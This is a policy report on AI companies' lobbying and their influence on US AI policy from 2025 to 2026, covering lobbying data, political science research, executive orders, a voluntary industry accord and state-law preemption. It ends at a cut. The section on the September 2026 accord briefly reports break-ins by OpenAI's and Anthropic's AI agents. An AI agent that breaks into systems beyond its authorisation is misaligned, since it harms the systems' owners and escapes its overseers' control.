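The number of people who lobby on AI has also grown quickly. Public Citizen found that 3,570 people, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. The number of organizations they represented rose from 304 to 1,024. The group's search also covered data centers and autonomous vehicles, but 90 percent of the 2025 lobbyists had mentioned AI itself.

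The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, and Intuit, which makes tax software, 51. Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Public Citizen also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other noncorporate clients made up the rest.

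That imbalance is the most worrying part of the count, because a congressional aide who wants to know what an AI bill would do will hear mostly from businesses. Those businesses may not agree with each other, since they include hospitals, banks, film studios and arms manufacturers as well as AI developers.

The total also makes AI lobbying look more concentrated than it is. A lobbyist who mentions AI once, in a filing mostly about Medicare, counts the same as one who spends the whole year on rules for frontier models. Public Citizen acknowledges that these lobbyists work on many issues, yet claims that their growing numbers have "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." Its evidence is that their numbers rose while Congress passed no significant AI regulation. That timing alone is weak support for the claim, because Congress fails to act on most issues.

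### What the forms leave out

Filers choose a broad category for each activity, such as taxes or defense, and then describe the topic in their own words. There is no category for AI, so researchers have to search for keywords. Filers also report a single sum for the quarter and do not have to divide it by topic. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other things, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $6 million went to AI.

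Companies do not have to disclose what they asked for in their lobbying filings, so serious accusations can be impossible to check against them. For example, Issue One alleges that Meta tried to insert legal immunity for its industry into the Kids Online Safety Act. Meta reported lobbying on bills about children's online safety, but this is consistent with both the allegation and ordinary objections to the bills.

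The law counts a person as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally has dinner with a cabinet secretary usually doesn't qualify. *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* (Goldman, 2025) describes a Washington gala filled with policymakers and AI lobbyists. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon helped sponsor it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the keynote speaker. Quarterly lobbying totals don't show who talked to whom at such an event, or about what.

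Federal lobbying disclosures can also leave out consulting work. The AI defense company TurbineOne gets advice on its AI messaging from the lobbying firm Forbes Tate, Bloomberg Government reported. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it doesn't disclose the fees. Companies can also pay for think-tank research on AI policy without reporting the payment as lobbying. States keep their own lobbying registers under their own rules, so the federal totals miss most of the work companies do on state AI bills.

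### How a headline total can mislead

Bloomberg Government reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Its analysts searched filings for AI and related terms, such as "robotics" and "big data." According to their method note, they counted a client's whole fee if a filing matched, even if the firm had also lobbied on other subjects, and left out what companies reported spending on their own lobbying. The first choice raises the total, and the second lowers it.

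Suppose a similar count covers three invented clients in one quarter. A hospital chain pays a lobbying firm $200,000, and 5 percent of the work concerns AI. An AI developer spends $1.2 million on its own lobbying staff and $300,000 on outside firms, all of it on AI policy. A data center builder pays a firm $100,000 to seek faster power connections, but the firm describes the work in its filing only as "energy infrastructure."

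| Client | Real spending on AI lobbying | Amount counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital chain | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| AI developer | $1,500,000 | $300,000 |
| Data center builder | $100,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,610,000 | $500,000 |

The count leaves out more than two-thirds of the real spending. But if 20 more hospital chains each hire a firm on the same terms, real spending rises only to $1.81 million, while the count rises to $4.5 million, about two and a half times the real figure. Bloomberg Government's total could therefore be too high or too low. The overcount is probably large, because lobbyists in almost every industry now mention AI, but the total also leaves out the AI developers' own staff, which is a large omission.

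### Hiring people who know the government

Much of the money pays for people with connections. Anthropic hired three outside lobbying firms in the two months ending in late January 2026, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). One of them, Avenue Solutions, mostly represents health care clients, and Anthropic had just launched a health care product.

The companies also recruit from both parties. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, worked in the Clinton White House and was Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 presidential campaign. His counterpart at Meta, Joel Kaplan, was a deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush. In 2025 Microsoft hired Lisa Monaco, President Biden's former deputy attorney general, to lead its global affairs. Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra from Biden's National Security Council to run its national security policy. It also hired Elizabeth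 Kelly, the first director of the federal AI Safety Institute, although her job there concerns beneficial uses of AI and not lobbying.

Former officials also work for the companies' trade groups. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona and former representative Garret Graves of Louisiana lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. Public Citizen also points to Richard Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the electricity grid. Glick's consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in rule-making discussions at PJM Interconnection. PJM runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. Lobbying data do not include efforts of this kind.

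*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tested whether clients pay lobbyists who used to work in government for what they know or for whom they know. Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy and procedure as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. If AI companies are also paying for connections, their hires from the Biden administration probably lost some of their value when Trump took office. The study did not measure whether the connections changed any policy.

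### Does the side with more money win?

Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. Earlier research had often focused on famous fights, where heavy spending and big policy changes are both more likely.

On most of the 98 issues, policy didn't change. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. Allies inside government mattered much more, and the side with more high-ranking officials on it won roughly three-quarters of the time.

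Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless. Rich and poor organizations often end up on the same side, which makes it harder to compare their success. Existing policy also reflects wealthy interests' earlier victories, so further spending may only preserve it.

For AI, this undercuts Public Citizen's claim about throttled regulation, because inaction is the normal result in Congress with or without heavy lobbying. That gives a large advantage to companies that want no new federal law and puts companies that want Congress to override state laws at a disadvantage, since they need a bill passed. The study is less informative about a subject as new as AI, where there are few settled policies to defend and early lobbying may matter more. It also doesn't cover options that never came up because no lobbyist worked on them.

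### What donors get

Donations might help donors get meetings with congressional officials, even if they don't change votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment in which a liberal political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the planned attendees were local campaign donors. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents.

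Offices arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff 2.4 percent of the time when they expected constituents and 12.5 percent of the time when they expected donors. Including other senior staff raises the rates to 5.5 and 18.8 percent. Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that donor status itself made a meeting more likely, though the numbers are small, with the 12.5 percent amounting to about eight offices.

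The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's position, and the attendees were individual donors, not companies or super PACs. An AI developer's lobbyists can usually get a meeting without donating, because officials want to hear about the technology. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's lobbyists met with lawmakers in both chambers and with officials at the White House, Commerce and Treasury. The result probably matters more for people on the other side, such as a parent worried about chatbots who has never given to a campaign and is much less likely than a donor to get past the junior staff.

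### Gilens and Page on economic elites

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the study people most often cite for the idea that the rich run the country. Gilens and Page gathered 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002 about proposed policy changes, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated how well the outcomes matched the views of people with middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and major interest groups.

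The views of middle-income people had almost no effect once the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups were taken into account. A policy change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18 percent chance of adoption, and one that four in five supported had about a 45 percent chance. Interest groups also influenced policy, and business groups did so more than mass-membership groups.

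Critics of Gilens and Page object that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method can miss real influence by middle-income people. Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this, arguing that ordinary people often get what they want, but mainly when the affluent happen to want it too.

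Gilens and Page's affluent group consists of people with household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012, including many engineers, dentists and married schoolteachers. Even if Gilens and Page are right, their result can't show that a few technology billionaires control policy. Their finding about interest groups is more relevant to AI companies, but it depends on the combined positions of all the groups involved. In AI policy, developers face opposition from copyright holders and sometimes from each other.

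### Why small effects can be worth paying for

Companies keep lobbying, which suggests they get something for it. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examines a 2004 law that let American multinationals bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. The companies that lobbied for the tax break saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

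The $220 figure comes from one bill that passed, and it assumes that the companies would have saved nothing without their lobbying. But companies that never lobbied could use the tax break too, and those with the most foreign profit had the most reason to lobby and would have saved the most anyway. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what AI companies gain from lobbying.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) used a better sample that included failed bills. Kang studied all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress and estimated how spending for and against each policy affected its chance of passing. The effect was very small, but the average return on lobbying spending was still over 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

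The same arithmetic could apply to Nvidia. If a lobbying campaign raised the chance of a $10 billion gain by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10 million, more than Nvidia spends on lobbying in a year. In late 2025 Nvidia won the Trump administration's approval to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Nvidia had lobbied on the semiconductor trade, but the timing alone doesn't show that its lobbying caused either decision. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that included a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

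Anthropic increased its quarterly lobbying spending more than fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, and overtook Nvidia. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it anyway, and its models went offline. Part of the increase followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since its early 2026 filings list military procurement and "acceptable use policy" among the topics. Companies lobby hardest when they are in trouble, so simply comparing spending with results can make lobbying look useless, or even harmful, when it is helping.

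## Did AI companies shape White House policy on AI safety?

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off an executive order on powerful AI models hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly phoned that morning to object. This is the best-documented case of outside pressure changing White House policy on AI safety. The evidence is weaker for two other decisions that critics cite, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the accord that Trump signed with six technology executives in September 2026. Trump already wanted AI to develop quickly to help the economy and stay ahead of China, so he may not have needed persuading.

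### Gifts, dinners and jobs

*Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a Public Citizen study (Claypool, 2026), reports that technology companies and their executives gave $35 million of the record $239 million in Trump's inaugural fund. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia each gave about $1 million. Claypool doesn't name Anthropic among the companies courting Trump. A company can't gain much advantage over its rivals from a gift that nearly all of them match, but it might fear being the only one not to give.

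Musk spent $290 million backing Trump in the 2024 election. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Companies have also helped pay for government events. When the administration launched a chatbot for government services in September 2026, the event program listed Google, SpaceX, Meta and the venture firm 8VC as sponsors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

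Trump denied in January 2025 that the billionaires at his inauguration would get anything in return. Claypool lists favors they have won since, including an order against state AI laws, faster construction of data centers and weaker enforcement of the law against large technology companies. The timing alone doesn't show that the gifts caused any of these changes.

Private meetings leave less of a record than donations. In the weeks before the inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin of Google, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon visited Trump at his Florida club, but little is known about what they asked for.

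Several officials came from the technology industry. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was an executive at Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, a month before Kratsios's office published the Action Plan. But officials who come from the industry don't always favor it. Gail Slater had lobbied for internet companies before Trump put her in charge of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department. She gained a reputation for being willing to challenge the big technology companies, and left after little more than a year.

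### David Sacks

Sacks, a former PayPal executive, gave $400,000 to super PACs backing Trump in 2024 and hosted a fundraiser that brought in $12 million for the campaign. Trump then made him White House AI and crypto czar, a post he held until late March 2026.

Sacks was a special government employee, a category for temporary or part-time government workers. Claypool argues that the administration has used the category to avoid normal ethics and transparency rules. However, the main federal conflict-of-interest law still bars special employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers for both crypto and AI. An official can grant such a waiver only after finding that the financial interest isn't large enough to be likely to affect the person's work.

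That finding is the formal defense of Sacks's position. He also says that he sold most of his AI assets. A New York Times investigation, which Claypool cites, found that he had kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help directly or indirectly. Both could be true, because the number of stakes doesn't show how much they are worth, and "ties to AI" could describe almost any recent software startup. But hundreds of small stakes spread across the industry would give their owner a reason to prefer light regulation.

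Sacks's defenders can also point out that he seems to believe what he says. According to Fortune (2025), he described himself as a "techno-realist," between those who want to speed AI up and those who want to restrain it, and compared stopping technology to "ordering the tides to stop." He also publicly attacked Anthropic for supporting regulation. Someone with these views would probably have given Trump the same advice without owning any shares. The conflict of interest would still be a problem, because outsiders can't tell which motive led to his advice, and ethics rules exist partly so that the public doesn't have to guess.

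### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump scrapped President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government (Pigman, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, 2026). Three days later, he directed officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." Kratsios's office then invited public comments and received more than 10,000.

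*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard study by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), examined what the commenters wanted. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and used an AI model to sort all 10,068 by type of author and general outlook. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else. That last group is mostly individuals but also includes universities, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo. The sorting by outlook is approximate, since two AI models gave the same label about 85 percent of the time in an initial check.

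Nearly all the large companies wanted American leadership in AI and light regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Microsoft and IBM favored voluntary standards, with an important role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Andreessen Horowitz asked the government to leave developers alone and "punish the bad actors" who misuse AI.

Anthropic disagreed with most of the others. It wanted to require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and it wanted stronger export controls, including on some model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Meta, which let anyone download its models' weights, said export controls on open models would only weaken the United States. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) described similar splits as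 soon as the comment period closed.

The Harvard study came out a month before the plan, so it covers only the requests. The most useful source on the results is an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which compared the final plan with comments from 755 organizations.

| Request | Who made it | Final plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
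| More energy infrastructure and fewer permit barriers | Amazon and others | Granted, with cuts to environmental rules |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | Granted, through research support |
| Stronger export controls | Anthropic | A top priority |
| Required testing for national security risks | Anthropic | No requirement, but more work on evaluation |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Much of the industry | Not mentioned |

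Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan* concluded that the major developers got nearly everything they had asked for except copyright exemptions. Georgetown Law described the plan's omission of copyright as "a surprising snub" to Silicon Valley. The snub was fairly mild, because Trump argued in his speech announcing the plan that copyright enforcement shouldn't hold back innovation. Still, the omission is hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's claim that the plan "was written by and for tech billionaires."

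Counting the requests that the plan granted also exaggerates the companies' influence. When Anthropic wants tighter export controls and Meta wants looser ones, almost any policy will please one of them. Some prominent parts of the plan also came from the administration. Few organizations had asked for action against "woke AI," for example, but Trump made it a priority and signed an order on it the day the plan was released.

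The IAPP also counted a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, meant to make sure they don't "unduly burden AI innovation," among the administration's own ideas. The review plainly helps technology companies. It wasn't among the main trends in the public comments, which suggests that either the White House thought of it alone or someone asked for it in private.

The strongest evidence against company influence is the timing. As Brookings (2025) notes, Trump set the goal of AI dominance in January, before the companies sent in their comments. But that only rules out the comments as the source of the goal. Sacks and Kratsios were working for Trump before he took office, and Musk had already spent heavily to get him elected. They may have shaped his views on AI, or he may have chosen them because they agreed with him. The public record fits both explanations, so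 the plan isn't a proven case of capture.

Public commenters didn't get some of what they wanted from the plan. It contained no copyright guidance, although nearly all of the individuals who wrote in were worried about copyright. It also lacked guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which many organizations wanted, including some that shared the administration's focus on fast development. However, people who send comments to the government aren't a representative sample of Americans, and the plan was only advisory.

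### The order Trump didn't sign in May 2026

In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company declined to release it publicly. Officials spent weeks drafting an executive order in response. The draft let developers voluntarily give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and it stated that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support for the voluntary testing, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

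Executives were already on their way to Washington for the signing when Trump postponed it. Sacks no longer held his White House post, but he had attended official briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose it. The night before the ceremony, according to Politico, he began to raise concerns that the government could one day make the voluntary reviews mandatory. He called Trump the next morning, to the surprise of White House staff, and made his usual argument about the race with China.

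Accounts differ on whether Musk and Zuckerberg also helped to stop the order. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks convinced Trump not to sign. Semafor's sources also said the three had persuaded the White House, by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk called the Post's report false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign." Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward.

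Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump spoke with all three between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. He also made the decision on Thursday morning, so the report doesn't settle whether he spoke with all of them before deciding. The evidence that a frontier AI developer blocked the order is therefore weaker than the evidence that Sacks, an investor with his own views, did.

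Trump told reporters that he didn't like "certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One of Axios's sources said Trump "just hates regulation." Officials had also been fighting over which department should do the testing, and people in the industry questioned why the Treasury would take a leading role in finding security flaws. These are all plausible reasons for a delay, but Trump's dislike of regulation and the quarrels between departments already existed when he was about to sign. The call from Sacks came that morning, so it very likely caused the postponement, or at least hastened it.

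Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed an order that was almost the same. Lennett (2026) compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and found one change to the testing program, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Both versions included the clause against licensing. Technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days, so they got most of the reduction they wanted. Politico called the change "the AI industry's latest victory" (quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). The companies may have won the change through ordinary negotiation, and it isn't clear how much the phone calls contributed.

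It is harder to say whether the public lost anything. One purpose of the order is to protect important computer systems from AI-assisted attacks, and more time for testing might reveal more dangers. However, under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners," before its public release. Those partners are supposed to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure, and a 90-day review could have delayed that work by two months. Participation is also voluntary, so a company could have ignored either deadline.

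Critics of the signed order disagreed about what was wrong with it. Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that such open-ended orders would give officials more ways to control how companies develop AI.

Republican voters seem to have wanted stronger oversight than either draft offered. In a poll of Republicans that the Future of Life Institute released the day after the cancellation, 79 percent favored government safety testing before release, and 87 percent thought the government should be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so the exact figures warrant some caution. But neither draft would have let the government block any model, so White House policy already fell short of what these voters wanted before Sacks called.

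### The testing framework of August 2026

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing program. On August 3 the administration announced that the framework was finished but didn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. A White House official said "many more" companies were involved.

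The companies' involvement has an innocent explanation. The order directed officials to design the framework with AI developers, and a voluntary program needs companies that are willing to join. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help people build hacking tools. But the administration could have published the rules for taking part without revealing the tests. Instead, three companies could propose changes to a document the public couldn't read, and outsiders couldn't tell which changes the government accepted.

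Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, sent the White House a letter about its "unpredictable approach." They mainly objected that the government had restricted American models without explaining its standards, and they asked what recourse the companies had. The restrictions included the June export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. A government controlled by the whole industry would probably not have done this to a leading developer. The restrictions could still benefit Anthropic's competitors, although officials had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

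### The accord of September 29, 2026

By late September, the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents were public knowledge, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and afterward announced that they had signed an accord.

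The signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, described the main steps. Each company would:

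- set up "robust internal controls";
- work with an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- form a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the auditors' reports.

The companies also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems or otherwise accessing them in unintended ways. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

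Trump called the accord "morally binding," apparently meaning that the companies would keep to it for fear of the consequences to themselves. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, adding that they would be "policing each other." House Speaker Mike Johnson more precisely called it a statement of principles and described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

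Fear of embarrassment is a real incentive, and these companies watch each other closely. But they can only object to violations they can see, and the reported terms don't require a company to publish an audit or hold back a model that fails one. Ordinary corporations also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the law punishes false accounts. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded to the accord by calling for "robust legal liability" and regulation. Some of the accord's steps were things the companies were already doing or had already promised.

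The evidence that a company shaped the text is stronger for the accord than for the Action Plan. Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord to Trump the week before, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles. In either case, the industry wrote its own standards in a few days, which left outsiders almost no time to object.

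However, writing the text does not mean that the companies prevented a stricter one. A stricter text was unlikely anyway, because on the day of the signing Trump said that the race with China would have no second place and promised that the government wouldn't limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. He also had a reason to want a ceremony, since voters were anxious about AI and angry about data centers, and the executives agreed to spend more on the communities where they build.

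The signatories didn't all want the same thing either. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been calling for a slowdown in AI development, and he told reporters at the White House that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion." If Meta's chief executive wrote the text and Amodei signed it while asking for more, the accord mostly reflects Meta's influence. Amodei may have decided that weak promises were better than none.

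The accord may have harmed the public if it took the place of something stronger. The administration has internally circulated a draft order that would create a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Such organizations can have real power. The one that oversees American stockbrokers, for example, can fine or expel its members. The draft stalled, but there is no good evidence that the accord was the reason. The accord is a small improvement over having no agreement, provided that the companies carry it out.

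There is little evidence that AI companies shaped White House policy on AI safety. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement within days, and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise." On November 6, after Democrats had made sweeping gains in the midterms, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) reported that the administration had called off a panel with the two executives, though it may not have been the committee Trump had in mind. The companies can keep their side of the agreement without the White House. Any of them could name its auditor and publish the auditor's findings.

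## Who pushed to override state AI laws, and how far did they get?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have all asked the federal government to override at least some state AI laws. Anthropic has opposed overriding them unless a federal standard replaces them. Despite nearly two years of lobbying, Congress had not passed a law to override them by early December 2026. President Trump had ordered his officials to fight state AI laws in court and through federal grants, but states kept passing them.

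Preemption matters so much to both sides because there is little federal AI law to take the place of state laws. Over two years, Congress considered 158 bills that mentioned AI but passed no comprehensive AI law, according to a Brennan Center count cited in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens more by September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), an opinion piece in favor of preemption, said that preemption could "instantly" eliminate hundreds of pending state bills, which is what safety campaigners fear.

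Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, as it did for medical privacy. It can also bar states from exceeding the federal standard, which is what the companies want. A president can't do either without Congress.

### What each company asked for in March 2025

When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies could share information with federal agencies and let them test models on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." In return, the companies would be protected from liability and from state rules on "frontier model security," the rules most directly concerned with catastrophic risk. They could stop cooperating at any time. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had already vetoed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress.

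Google wanted the federal government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development." Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that OpenAI and Meta, which also asked for preemption, both cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek to support policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. The argument about China may still be right, but it can't be the original reason for their requests.

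In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), Andreessen Horowitz proposed a different division of authority, with Washington leading on AI models and states policing harmful conduct within their borders. The firm also wanted developers left alone, so its proposal would have given the federal government authority over model development while asking it to use little of that authority.

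Microsoft preferred voluntary standards but also supported laws against deepfake fraud, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Anthropic's (2025) ten-page submission contained no request to override state laws.

### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for overriding state AI laws is the cost of complying with them. NetChoice (2025), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told the White House that a 50-state patchwork creates "impossible compliance burdens." The burden is heaviest for small companies, and Ramaswamy and colleagues note that some startups have no lawyer on staff.

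This is a fair complaint about laws that cover any business using AI for important decisions, such as Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. It is weaker against laws on frontier models, since California's reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI cited 781 state bills, but that count is a poor measure of the burden because most state bills never pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state proposals through June 2026, found that the strictest ones had made little progress, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law. A developer that already does what several states require mainly faces extra paperwork.

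Companies also say that state laws will impose conflicting duties. Strictly speaking, two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. If one state requires companies to report an incident within 15 days and another within 3, a company can comply with both by reporting to each within 3. Different definitions of an "incident" are a more realistic nuisance, because staff may have to assess the same event several times.

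The argument from interstate commerce is stronger. A developer usually trains a model once and releases it nationwide, so a California rule on training affects people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. That gives Congress good reason to regulate how companies build models, but little reason to stop Colorado from regulating how a Denver landlord uses software to screen tenants.

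OpenAI added that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. But the same is true of federal laws, so this is an argument against burdensome rules in general, not a reason to prefer national rules to state ones.

### The case for leaving the states free to act

States can act while Congress is deadlocked, and a mistake in one state does less damage than a national mistake. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*, which calls for a national framework, summarizes the critics' view that states should serve as "laboratories of democracy" for new technologies. Legislatures that act later can copy what worked.

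When states write their own AI laws, a company that defeats a bill in one state may still face it in the next. If Congress barred states from passing stricter rules than its own, a weak federal law would protect the industry nationwide. But many state legislators work part-time with few staff, which may make them easier for a well-funded lobbyist to persuade than a congressional committee. Preemption would help the industry most if Congress were slow to fix a weak federal law, and its record on AI suggests it would be.

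### If nothing replaces the state laws

Most of the case for replacing state AI laws with a national rule works only if Congress writes that rule. The interstate commerce argument is a reason for Congress to write it, so the argument fails if Congress writes nothing. Abolishing state laws would end any conflicts between them, but so would a common standard. The cost argument holds even without a national rule, since companies spend nothing on complying with laws that don't exist, but it applies equally to every safety law, including those whose benefits far exceed their cost.

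Supporters of preemption can reply that general laws against fraud, discrimination and negligence would still apply when someone uses AI. Andreessen Horowitz would rather rely on such laws. However, they wouldn't usually require a developer to publish its safety plans or report a near miss before anyone is hurt.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. The Institute for Law & AI later wrote that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing."

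The Senate planned to pass the bill under budget rules that require only a simple majority but limit the bill to fiscal matters. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund. Opponents feared that the condition could also endanger the government's $42 billion rural broadband program.

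Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, the Financial Times reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told senators in May that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Microsoft was divided, and its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticized the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a New York Times essay and proposed a federal transparency standard.

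| Company | Request in March 2025 | Position on the moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Override state rules on frontier model security | Wanted a single, light federal framework |
| Google | Override state rules on frontier AI development | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Override state AI laws | Lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | Voluntary standards | Lobbied for it, though its chief scientist objected |
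| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal lead on models, with states policing harmful conduct | Supported it |
| Anthropic | No request to override state laws | Opposed it |

### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it

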